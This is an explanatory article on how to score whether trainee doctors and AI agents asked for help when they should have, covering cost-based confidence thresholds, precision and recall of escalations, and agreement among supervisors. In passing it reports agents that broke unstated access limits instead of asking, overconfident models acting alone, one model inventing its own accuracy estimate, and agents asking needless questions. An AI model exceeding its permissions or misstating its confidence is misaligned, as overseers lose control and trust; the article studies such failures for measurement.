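# How to judge whether a request for help was warranted when scoring trainees and AI agents

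## What a score for asking for help has to establish

Escalation means passing a decision, or a question about it, to someone with more authority, knowledge or information. Hospitals rely on it when they leave junior doctors in charge of patients overnight, as do software companies when they let an AI agent (a language model that can run code or operate a browser) work unsupervised for long stretches. To score how well a trainee or agent judges when to ask for help, they need a record of who asked and when, and a way to tell whether each request was necessary.

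Residents are doctors in specialist training, and attending physicians are the senior doctors who supervise them. *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* describes overnight shifts at the University of Toronto that run from 5 pm to 8 am with no attending in the hospital. Residents can phone an attending for support, but the senior resident has final responsibility for care overnight. Suppose that at three in the morning a resident admits a man with pneumonia whose blood pressure has drifted down since he arrived. She could wake the attending, but she decides to give him fluids and check him again in an hour.

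A coding agent can face a similar choice. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests such agents by giving them an incomplete brief for new software and letting them question a simulated client who has the full requirements. Once an agent ends the questioning, it has to build the software without further guidance. For example, if the brief for a booking site leaves out whether customers who cancel get their money back, the agent can ask the client or pick a refund rule itself.

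An observer can record with near certainty whether a resident phoned or an agent asked for help, but that doesn't establish whether the choice was a good one. Counting every request as a sign of weakness would also be a mistake. *Learning Out of Hours*, a review of how junior doctors train on nights and weekends, describes recognising that a situation exceeds one's competence and getting help as "itself an exercise of clinical judgement".

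### Four possible results

Crossing what the trainee or agent did with what it should have done gives four cells.

| | Should have escalated | Should have handled the case alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | Warranted escalation | Unneeded escalation |
| **Handled the case alone** | Missed escalation | Case rightly handled alone |

The rows come from observation, and the columns come from a reference standard, the procedure the scorer uses to decide whether escalation was warranted in a case. The term comes from research on diagnostic tests, where investigators check a new test against the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Here the standard could be a panel of attendings who read the night's charts, or a list of triggers that the hospital wrote in advance. "Warranted" always means warranted by some standard, so a scorer who switches standards can move the pneumonia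 case from one column to the other even though the resident did the same thing. Where any standard should draw the line depends partly on how bad a wrong independent action would be compared with a phone call.

Asking for help too rarely and asking too often both do harm. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018) draws together 90 papers on how trainee doctors learn from their supervisors. It reports that trainees who fail to seek support put patients at risk, while those who seek it too often get worse evaluations and lose credibility. Only 17 of the papers contributed to its account of how trainees seek support, compared with 31 for how supervisors decide to trust them.

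Missed escalations are the hardest of the four to find because there is no request to record. Sagasser, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Self-entrustment*, observed seven first-year trainees in Dutch general practices through 112 patient encounters. One trainee saw a patient with an eczema-like complaint, did not know exactly what it was, and deliberately chose not to consult her supervisor. An observer can record that she handled the encounter alone and still not know whether it was a missed escalation. Asking the trainee does not solve the problem, because a trainee who is unaware of her own incompetence feels no need to call. Trainees in the study relied on their sense of confidence when deciding whether to consult, and part of the supervisors' work was to spot incompetence that the trainees did not recognize.

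An agent can finish a task without asking for help when it should have. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on 48 tasks, with full instructions and with incomplete ones. When the missing information concerned a constraint, such as what the agent had permission to access, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Checking only whether the work was finished would have revealed little of this problem. Some of the instructions omitted the restriction entirely, so the standard also has to settle whether an agent should have asked about a rule it had no hint of.

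### Why the escalation rate cannot serve as the score

The easiest number to collect is the escalation rate, the share of cases in which the trainee or agent asked for help. In a hypothetical example, four residents each work through the same 100 cases, ten of which warrant a call to the attending.

| Resident | Calls | Warranted | Unneeded | Missed | Rightly handled alone | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
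| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 33% | 100% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 90 | 100% | 40% |

Residents A and B both call for help in 10% of cases. A chart of escalation rates would show no difference between them, even though A calls about the ten patients who need it and B calls about ten others.

A resident's escalation rate does not show how many of the escalations were warranted, even when the share of cases that warrant one is known. Let *e* be the escalation rate, *b* the share of cases that warrant escalation, and *w* the share of cases in which the resident made a warranted escalation. Unneeded escalations then make up *e* − *w* of all cases, missed escalations make up *b* − *w*, and the remaining 1 − *e* − *b* + *w* are cases rightly handled alone. For a given *e* and *b*, *w* can lie anywhere from zero (or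 *e* + *b* − 1, if that is larger) up to the smaller of *e* and *b*. If both are 10%, *w* can be anything from 0, as with B, to 10%, as with A. The scorer therefore has to know which cases warranted escalation, not just how many.

Two ratios use that knowledge. Precision is the share of a resident's escalations that were warranted, *w*/*e*. Recall is the share of cases warranting escalation that the resident escalated, *w*/*b*. C never misses a patient who needs the attending but wakes the attending twenty times unnecessarily, so recall is perfect and precision is poor. D's precision is perfect because all four calls were warranted, but recall is poor because D missed six other cases that needed the attending. Recall takes more work to measure than precision. An attending who reviews only the calls D made will find no mistakes, because the six missed escalations are among the 96 cases D handled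 alone. Finding them requires reviewing those cases, or a fair sample of them.

Much of the published research on asking for help reports rates and counts, which don't show whether the requests were warranted. The AI developer Anthropic examined 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The company takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. The warning is justified because the same increase would appear whether the agent asked where it needed to or at the wrong points of harder jobs.

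A falling rate of requests for help is no easier to interpret. In *First-year residents’ experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*, residents at five hospitals said they had a higher threshold for seeking senior help on evening and night shifts. If they call less at night as a result, they may be failing to ask for help when they need it, or they may be skipping unnecessary calls.

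Counting questions has the same weakness. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model, CLARITI, trained to ask clarifying questions that are relevant to a software task and that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's performance (36.80%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. GPT-5's extra questions brought no visible advantage, so a scorer who rewarded asking for its own sake would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 above CLARITI.

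*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that comes closer to precision. Simulated users restated web tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements, and nine AI models carried out the tasks in a browser, with the option of asking the user questions. Only 24% of the 609 questions that the agents asked, or about 146, targeted a requirement that the user had omitted. That percentage is the agents' precision if a question counts as warranted only when it targets an omitted requirement. This standard is narrow, because it might exclude a question that seeks the user's approval before spending money, which many users would want. The figure also doesn't give recall, which depends on how many omitted requirements the agents never asked about.

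### The scoring inference

Specialists in educational testing have a framework for the step that a raw rate skips. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as an argument made up of a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the chain for teachers of medicine. The first inference, scoring, goes from an observed performance to a recorded score. Generalisation goes from scores on the cases tested to performance across the whole range that the test covers. Extrapolation goes from the test to real work, and the last inference is that this performance justifies a decision about the person. For the resident on nights, the argument would be that she was right to call about these patients and right not to call about those, that she would judge similar cases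 equally well, that she would do so on a real ward at three in the morning, and that the hospital can therefore leave her in charge overnight.

In many tests the first link, the scoring inference, is easy to support. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* covers a checklist for setting up a surgical robot, on which a rater marks each defined, observable step as done or not done. Raters can make mistakes, but they score very nearly what they see. For escalation, however, the scoring inference is the step from an observed act (asked or did not ask) to a score that marks the act as right or wrong, and only the reference standard can support that step.

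Li and colleagues' study includes an example of this step going wrong. A simulated older user wanted to hire someone through a freelancing site and told the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before it sent the offer. The automatic checker tested whether the offer had gone out, so it recorded a failure, but the user gave the agent five out of five. Of the task-user pairings in which agents lost points, 11.2% were cases where the agent stopped as the user had requested.

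An error at this first link affects the rest of the chain, and the later checks are poor at catching it. In the example of the invented residents, the scorer's standard might recognise only the five most obvious of the ten cases that warrant a call. If D's four calls were all about those obvious cases, as is likely for a hesitant trainee, D would appear to have missed one case instead of six, and D's recall would rise from 40% to 80%. A, who called about all ten, would appear to have made five unneeded calls, and A's precision would drop from 100% to 50%. A programme that wants residents to call the attending only with good reason would then send D to work alone first.

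Testing D on a thousand cases would not reveal that the true figure was 40%. Generalisation would look excellent, because the larger sample would estimate the 80% more precisely. Comparing the test score with D's record on the ward would not reveal the error either, if the people who scored the ward cases overlooked the same kinds of subtle case. The two scores would agree, which looks like good evidence for extrapolation, and the decision to let D work unsupervised would rest on scores that contain the same error.

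People already make such decisions, usually without a formal score. Wiese and colleagues report that trainees who actively request help can receive closer supervision and fewer opportunities, so some supervisors evidently treat the request as evidence about competence. Users of AI agents tend to loosen their supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic attributes this to trust that builds with use, but that trust can rest on a run of tasks in which the agent failed to ask for help when it should have, but happened to cause no visible harm.

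Cook and Hatala hold that an assessment with greater impact or risk merits more and better evidence. The evidence for the robot checklist, for example, was good enough for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. Cook and Hatala also advise assessors to write down their assumptions before collecting any data and to test the most doubtful ones first. For a score on asking for help, the most doubtful assumption is nearly always that the scorer can tell whether a request was warranted.

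### The candidate standards

Scorers have five main ways to decide whether a case warranted a request for help. They can ask experienced supervisors whether they would have wanted the call, although supervisors do not all apply the same standard. They can use written criteria that list in advance the circumstances requiring escalation. They can build the need into the test, as *SWE-Clar* does by withholding requirements that only the client can supply. They can judge by the outcome for the patient or the task. Or they can compare what happened with what would have happened had the trainee or agent made the other choice.

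AI researchers also use risk-coverage measures, which score a system's whole policy (its general rule for when to ask) but don't show whether any particular escalation was warranted. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles without escalating or abstaining (declining to answer or act, whether or not anyone else takes over the case). Selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Researchers score the policy by plotting selective risk against coverage.

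## Defining a warranted escalation before judging any case

Attendings who review the pneumonia case could each mean something different by a warranted call. One might ask whether the resident was unsure of her plan, another whether hospital policy required her to phone, and a third whether the patient later got worse. The scorer has to settle on a meaning before anyone labels a case. The most exact definition available comes from decision theory and compares the expected loss from acting alone with the loss from asking.

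### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the resident's own decision is right, *W* the cost of a wrong independent action and *A* the cost of one escalation. If she acts alone, she has a 1 − *p* chance of incurring *W*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If she phones, the cost is *A*, assuming for now that the attending always gets the answer right. A call is warranted when acting alone has the higher expected cost:

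(1 − *p*)*W* > *A*

Dividing both sides by *W* and rearranging gives:

*p* < 1 − *A*/*W*

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, and a resident should call whenever her chance of being right is below it. The ratio *W*/*A* is the harm from a wrong independent action divided by the burden of one escalation. If it is 4, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If she has an 80% chance of being right, the expected harm of acting alone is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the burden of a call, so she should act. At 70%, it rises to 1.2 times, so she should call.

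The rule comes from Chow's work on machines that sort inputs into categories. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when such a machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit Chow with the version based on costs, in which the machine abstains when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, so the threshold is 80%, and the machine should answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%. A scorer likewise doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only which side of the threshold it falls on.

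The threshold rises quickly with the stakes, from 50% at a cost ratio of 2 to 90% at 10 and 99% at 100. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that people who build AI systems must let operators adjust the threshold when the stakes change. A hospital that scores residents on both minor ailments and septic shock must also be able to adjust it.

The ratio is hard to set, because few hospitals could say how many phone calls a case of septic shock is worth. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the harm of errors and the burden of calls may be measured in different units, and they analyse two alternatives. A designer can set the highest acceptable error rate among the cases the system handles alone, or the smallest share of cases it must handle alone. They prove that both lead to a cut-off on expected risk, but the position of the cut-off then depends on the mix of cases. With a fixed error rate,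 the system can make a few risky decisions on a ward full of easy patients, so a borderline patient might warrant a call on one ward and not on another. A rough ratio is therefore better than no ratio for labelling single cases.

### When the supervisor can be wrong

Attendings make mistakes too, and a call that ends in a wrong answer costs *A* and *W* together. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out the threshold for a small AI model that can hand a task to a larger but fallible one. If the supervisor is right with probability *q*, the expected cost of escalating is *A* + (1 − *q*)*W*, and the resident should call when:

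*p* < *q* − *A*/*W*

If the attending errs in 10% of cases and the cost ratio is still 4, the threshold falls from 75% to 90% − 25% = 65%. At 70% confidence, acting alone has an expected cost of 1.2 calls, while calling has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so the call is no longer warranted. At 60% confidence, the call is still warranted because the expected cost of acting alone rises to 1.6.

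When stakes are high, the supervisor's reliability matters more than the burden of the call. At a cost ratio of 100, the call itself lowers the threshold by one percentage point, while a 10% supervisor error rate lowers it by ten. A scorer who focuses on the burden of a night-time phone call and assumes that attendings are always right is therefore neglecting the larger factor.

Shaikh's formula uses one value of *q* for every case, but supervisors tend to struggle with some of the cases that trainees struggle with. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states Chow's rule case by case, so that you defer if your own expected loss on this input exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to make this choice. Suppose a patient has a rare disease,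 which the resident has a 60% chance of treating correctly and the attending 70%. Calling the attending reduces the risk of error by ten points. At a cost ratio of 4, that reduction is worth only 0.4 calls, so the call is not warranted. A scorer using the attending's average of 90% would have marked it as warranted. It may be better to phone a specialist, so the standard should also name who the resident could have called.

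### Testing whether language models follow the rule

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) used the cost rule as a reference standard for AI. They gave eight language models, two from each of four families, scenarios drawn from large sets of recorded human decisions. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate more highly. The recorded decision served as the right answer.

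Most scenarios gave the accuracy of a simple statistical model on cases of that kind, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The language model made its own prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers used the stated accuracy to determine the correct action in advance. At a cost ratio of 4, a model should escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%.

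They first estimated each model's implicit threshold for escalating when the prompt did not mention costs. They fitted a straight line to the model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and took the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. The cost rule can be used in reverse to calculate the cost ratio a threshold implies. GPT-5-mini behaved as if a wrong action cost about twice as much as an escalation, and the smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, as if it cost eleven times as much. Neither threshold was wrong, since the prompt did not state the cost of an error, but a company that replaced one model with the other would unintentionally change its escalation policy.

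The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The measure is indirect because it assumes that a model responds to its own estimate as it would to a stated figure. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Such errors change when an agent escalates. If an agent overrates its chance of being right by ten points and applies a 75% threshold, it will act alone when its true chance is only 65%.

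GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 75.8% when the prompt specified that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. More reasoning raised the share to 73.2% without that information and to 87.1% with it. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, barely improved with either change alone but rose from 62.0% to 78.8% with both.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly 100% of the time in nearly every test, including on the film task, which they had left out of training. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, its score fell to about 84%. The model invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic on it correctly. This did little harm at a cost ratio of 50, where almost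 any estimate leads to the same decision, but at a ratio of 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The arithmetic is easy once *p* is known, but a resident on a ward or an agent in a real codebase isn't told *p*, and the scorer doesn't know it either. Shaikh proves a similar result, that the avoidable loss from an escalation policy depends on how well calibrated its estimates are (whether decisions rated 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time).

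The tests covered only choices between two options with fixed, known costs, and the cost rule behind them assumes that the human always answers correctly. The eight models are small or old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current agents. The method should apply to newer models better than the percentages do, since anyone can vary the stated accuracy and see where a model starts to escalate.

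### Grounds the cost rule does not cover

A call can be warranted even when the resident is almost certainly right. For *Strategies for Effective On-Call Supervision for Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Farnan, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 44 attendings and 46 residents at the University of Chicago about recent nights on call. End-of-life and legal issues came up as reasons to contact an attending in 46 of the 90 interviews, and transitions of care, such as a move to intensive care, came up in 43. Uncertainty about a decision, the reason that best fits the cost rule, came up in 40. Help with the hospital system, such as getting a specialist to see a patient sooner, came up in 22, but 18 of those interviews were with attendings, so residents may not have thought of it as a reason to call.

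Some of these calls fulfil a duty to notify. One attending had a standing order that residents page whenever a patient died, deteriorated or went to intensive care. After a death there may be no decision left to get wrong, so *p* has no meaning, but the attending still needs to know. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) requires each American residency programme it accredits to set guidelines for when residents must contact a supervisor. If the scorer adopts those guidelines, a resident who doesn't make a required call has missed an escalation, even if her care was good.

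The ACGME also requires residents to know the limits of their authority. A resident may be 99% sure that a dying patient's family wants to stop treatment and still have no right to change the goals of care on her own. An agent may be just as sure that its user would approve a purchase but lack the authority to make it. For these cases, a flat requirement to ask is simpler than giving *W* an enormous value in the cost rule, and closer to what people mean by authority. Even with an enormous *W*, the rule would let a sufficiently confident agent act without asking.

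Missing information is harder to classify as a ground for escalation, because the person or agent may be able to find it without help. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* separates gaps that an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The cost rule compares acting with asking, and leaves out looking things up. If an agent asks which database a booking site uses when the answer is in a file it can open, the question is unnecessary no matter how unsure the agent was. The refund policy is different because no file contains it. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a summary of Anthropic's research on Claude Code, the agent's most common reasons for stopping to ask were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information (21%) and clarify a vague request (13%). In many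 of the choices between approaches, either option might work and the user may just prefer one, so these stops would be hard to label using a standard based only on the chance of error.

Trainees also ask in order to learn. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt?*, describe help-seeking during consultations as important for both patients' safety and trainees' development. But *Overnight resident supervision* records the concern that closer oversight reduces residents' autonomy and could ultimately produce less qualified doctors. The cost rule can include both effects in *A*. At a cost ratio of 4, if the attending's explanation is worth half the cost of the call, the net cost of asking halves and the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. If handing over the decision would instead lose the resident practice worth half the cost of the call, the threshold drops to 62.5%. A scorer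 who counts learning has to specify beforehand which effect applies to which kinds of case, or supervisors will be able to justify either label afterwards.

A trainee may also weigh the risk to her credibility. For *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues observed teaching teams in three Canadian hospitals for 216 hours and carried out 36 in-depth interviews. Trainees believed that frequent or inappropriate requests threatened their credibility, and they protected it by saving up requests for a good moment or making a plan before they asked. If losing credibility matters as much to a resident as the call does to the hospital, her cost of asking doubles, and her own threshold at a cost ratio of 4 is 50%. At 60% confidence she will keep quiet, though the hospital would want her to phone. The standard should leave her loss of credibility out of *A*, because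 including it would score her silence as good judgment. She will then be marked as having missed an escalation, but part of the remedy may lie with the attendings she is afraid to call.

### What was knowable at the time

One resident in Farnan and colleagues' study was very worried about a patient whose sodium had risen too fast. The resident thought about calling the attending but did not, because it was one or two in the morning. The patient was fine a few hours later, but the resident admitted that an intern who felt that uneasy should have told someone.

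On the resident's own account, this was a missed escalation when it happened, and the good result did not change that. The cost rule gives the same answer, because *p* is the chance of being right given the evidence available when the resident decides. If a resident has a 70% chance of being right in each of 100 cases, with a cost ratio of 4 and a reliable attending, she should call in all 100, even though her own plan would have worked in about 70. A scorer who judges each call by whether her plan would have worked will mark those 70 as unneeded. If her chance of being right is 80%, she should act alone in all 100 cases, and the same scorer will mark about 20 of them as missed escalations. Even a reviewer who means to judge only the decision may let the outcome affect the rating, an effect called outcome bias.

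"Knowable" has to include more than what the resident had in mind. If a worrying blood result was on the computer at three o'clock and she did not open it, the scorer should count it, since checking was part of her job, but should not count a result that the laboratory reported at six. The same test settles most of the cases in Huang and colleagues' study where the instructions left out a restriction. If nothing in the task or the files hinted at a limit on access, the agent did not miss an escalation by failing to ask about it, although the breach is still a problem for whoever wrote the instructions. But if tasks of that type nearly always carry such limits, a careful agent would have asked.

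Evidence also changes during a case. Shaikh's model updates its estimate of *p* as the work proceeds, and Shaikh points out that the simple threshold leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. The resident who gives fluids and plans to look again in an hour may be right to wait, provided she will learn a lot in that hour and the delay carries little risk. The scorer therefore has two decisions to judge, one at three o'clock and one at four, after she has seen how the patient responded. If his blood pressure is still falling at four and she decides to wait another hour, the first decision may have been sound and the second a missed escalation.

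### Whose competence counts

Suppose a first-year resident has a 60% chance of managing a patient correctly, and a resident about to finish training has a 95% chance. With a cost ratio of 4 and a reliable attending, a call about that patient is warranted for the first-year resident but unneeded for the senior one. The cost rule doesn't require an ideal decision-maker. Franc and colleagues show that for any fixed classifier, even a poor one, the best policy for when to abstain depends on that classifier's own expected risk.

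Medical accreditation rules, as reproduced in LSU GME's *Patient Safety, Quality Improvement, Supervision, and Accountability*, also require programmes to match supervision to each resident's training and ability and to the patient's condition. CRICO (2026), the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, gives similar advice and adds the potential consequences of error as a factor.

Under a personal standard, a resident who knows less earns credit for more of her calls for help. This seems to reward weakness, but it is right for a score of judgment, because a weak resident who recognises her limits has judged well. A separate test of knowledge should record that she has a lot to learn. Programmes could more easily hold everyone to what a typical resident in that year could do, but that standard penalises a struggling resident for calls that protect her patients, which is the more dangerous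 mistake.

A personal standard requires more evidence, because the scorer needs to know how often this resident is right about similar cases, not just how confident she is. If she feels 95% sure about a kind of case that she gets right 60% of the time, a call is warranted even if she sees no need for it. If a programme has too few cases to estimate her accuracy on unusual ones, it could start from the average for her year and adjust as her record grows.

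For an AI agent, the individual is a particular version of a model with particular tools. A question that was warranted from last year's model, because that model would probably have guessed wrong, may not be warranted from its successor on the same test case. Labels based on the agent's chance of error therefore go out of date, and the scorer has to recheck them for each new version. Labels based on authority, or on preferences that only the user knows, last longer.

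### What to write down first

Scorers should write these choices down before anyone sees a case, and they should tell the trainee or agent about any that affect what it is supposed to do. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which advises and defends doctors, recommends that supervisors and trainees discuss when to call for help as soon as they start working together. Otherwise, a trainee may fail to call for help only because nobody told them to.

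The scorer should also decide how to treat cases close to the threshold. At a cost ratio of 4 with a reliable attending, a resident who acts alone when *p* is 74% adds an expected cost of 0.04 calls, compared with 1.4 calls when *p* is 40%. Giving both the same penalty would be hard to defend, particularly when the estimate of *p* could easily be off by five points. The values below are invented to show how specific the entries need to be.

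| Choice | Resident on nights | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds that always require escalation | Death, transfer to intensive care, change in goals of care | Spending money, changing access permissions |
| Whose costs count | Patient, attending and hospital | Client |
| Cost ratio | 50 | 10 |
| Supervisor's reliability | 97% | 100% on the client's own preferences |
| Confidence threshold | 97% − 2% = 95% | 100% − 10% = 90% |
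| Whose competence | This resident's record on similar cases | This model version with these tools |
| Evidence that counts | Bedside findings and results available when she decided | The brief and every file the agent could open |
| When to judge | At admission and at each recheck | Before the agent writes code that depends on the answer |
| Borderline cases | No label within 2 points of the threshold | No label within 5 points of the threshold |

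## Using supervisors' judgment as the standard

A scorer can ask attendings whether the resident should have phoned about the man with pneumonia. Attendings take such calls and can weigh details that no rule written in advance would cover. But two attendings may answer differently, so the scorer also has to find out how often they agree and why they differ.

### Collecting the judgments

The scorer first draws a sample of cases, including some that the resident handled alone, and summarizes each up to the point where she had to decide whether to call an attending. The summary should leave out whether she called, because judges who know may defer to her choice. It should also leave out what happened to the patient afterward, to guard against outcome bias. At least two attendings then read each summary separately and answer the same question, such as "Should this resident have contacted an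 attending before going ahead?"

Cummins, Barry and colleagues (2023) followed much of this procedure in *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department*, asking clinicians whether 306 visits to Irish emergency departments were appropriate. A research nurse wrote an anonymous summary of each visit and trained the reviewers, who worked independently. However, the summaries listed tests and treatments given after arrival, which patients could not have known about when they decided to come. Summaries of night shifts written this way would give the judges information the resident didn't have. In *Understanding the factors that affect the appropriateness of rheumatology referrals*, van den Broek-Altenburg, Atherly and colleagues (2021) timed the judgments better by having rheumatologists judge each referral before the clinic scheduled the visit.

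A yes-or-no answer is easy to turn into a label, but a graded scale shows which cases are borderline. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* (Castanelli, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a nine-point scale on which supervisors in Australia and New Zealand rate how much supervision a trainee needs for a case. At 1, the supervisor would not leave the trainee alone in the operating theatre. At 5, the supervisor could leave but would expect to hear about any significant problem, and at 9 the trainee need not make contact. These descriptions tie each rating to something the supervisor would do. To judge escalations, the scorer would ask for a rating at each decision, because a trainee may need help with only one part of a case.

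Judges should record their answers before discussing them. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of reviewers read records from English general practices. When they worked alone, both saw a missed opportunity in only 35 of the 207 consultations where at least one did (17%). When they reviewed the records jointly, the figure was 89 of 105 (85%). The joint figure shows that two people could agree after talking, but another pair might have agreed on a different answer, so the independent figure is the better guide to how much a label depends on who judged the case.

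### Measuring agreement

Suppose two attendings review the same 100 cases. Each marks ten as warranting a call, but only three cases are on both lists. They agree about those three and about the 83 that neither marked, or 86% of cases. Most of this agreement arises because both mark so few cases. If each had picked ten at random, they would on average both mark 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%.

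Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two judges. Researchers often call values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and those between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but a scorer can't tell from these words whether the labels are good enough for grading. A resident who phoned about exactly the ten cases on one attending's list would have 100% precision and recall by that attending's standard, but 30% on both by the other attending's.

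Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If the attendings still agreed on 86 cases but each applied the label to half of the 100, the agreement expected by chance would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.72. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from samples with different mixes of cases.

Judges can agree poorly on the cases that matter most even when their overall kappa is respectable. The reviewers of general practice records sorted 2,064 consultations into three categories (no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity) with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed on 1,640 consultations, but both saw a missed opportunity in only 35 of them. Merging the other two categories lowers kappa to about 0.25. A scorer looking for missed escalations should therefore report kappa along with how many cases both judges marked as missed and how many only one did.

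Pooling different kinds of cases can also raise kappa. In *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians graded AI models' replies to people in crisis. Their kappa was 0.64 across all 2,908 judgments, but averaged only 0.43 when calculated separately for each aspect of the replies. *DistressBench* attributes most of that drop to aspects on which nearly all replies earned the same grade, where even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Kappa could rise in the same way if a hospital pooled patient deaths, which nearly always warrant a call, with routine laboratory orders, which rarely do.

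For graded scales, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It divides the variance between cases (how widely their ratings are spread) by the total variance, which includes differences between judges and leftover error:

ICC = case variance/(case variance + judge variance + error variance)

If one attending rates three cases 2, 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale and another rates them 5, 7 and 9, the ordinary correlation is perfect because the ratings rise together. An intraclass correlation that counts the constant three-point gap is 0.47, which is the case variance of 4 divided by the total variance of 8.5. The other 4.5 is variance between judges, and there is no leftover error. Some versions of the intraclass correlation ignore a constant gap, but a scorer should use one that counts it, because an attending who always wants three points more supervision will also want more calls.

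### What residents and attendings say about the same cases

Loo, Puri and colleagues (2012), in *Page Me if You Need Me*, surveyed 79 residents and 35 attendings in one American internal medicine programme about six short cases. In one, a patient had an unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and needed a chest tube; 85% of attendings wanted a call, but only 31% of residents said they would make one. In five of the six cases, attendings were clearly more likely to want a call than residents were to make one. Only 43% of the faculty took part, and those who cared most about hearing from residents may have been more likely to respond.

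Palakshappa and colleagues ran a larger survey at MassGeneral Hospital for Children in Boston, asking 62 residents and 50 supervising physicians about 34 after-hours scenarios. The Hospitalist's *Residents, supervising physicians differ on when to communicate* reports that the groups differed significantly on 17 scenarios, and that in all 17 more supervisors than residents wanted an immediate call. The gap was widest for an angry parent or relative, where the odds of wanting an immediate call were nearly 16 times as high among supervisors. Both groups largely agreed that residents should call at once about a death or a rapid deterioration, and that routine laboratory orders could wait until morning. At another teaching hospital, 79% of the hospitalists surveyed (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) wanted to hear within an hour or two about an unexpected change in a patient's mental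 state, compared with 29% of residents.

Trainees sometimes want more supervision than their supervisors would give. Castanelli and colleagues collected separate ratings from 113 pairs of anaesthesia trainees and supervisors, with lower ratings meaning more supervision. Trainees' ratings averaged 6.1 and supervisors' 6.8. The intraclass correlation was 0.67, but the two ratings matched exactly in only 32% of cases. Each pair had just worked on a real case together, often one the trainee had chosen for assessment, so they had more in common than two groups answering a survey.

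None of these comparisons measures agreement among supervisors. Attendings could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from every resident. Attendings split 85% to 15% on the pneumothorax case, so two drawn at random would give the same answer about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). One case is not enough to calculate a useful kappa, because kappa depends on how judgments vary from case to case. The Boston survey provides a more direct sign of disagreement. Senior attendings were more likely than junior ones to want immediate calls about falls, worsening pain, angry relatives and the use of restraints, according to Medical Xpress' *When should pediatric residents consult supervisors on issues that come up* (2015).

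### How often supervisors agree with each other

Kappas for whether a trainee should have called for help in a particular case are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from doctors judging whether a referral or hospital visit was appropriate, which also means deciding whether someone needed more expert help.

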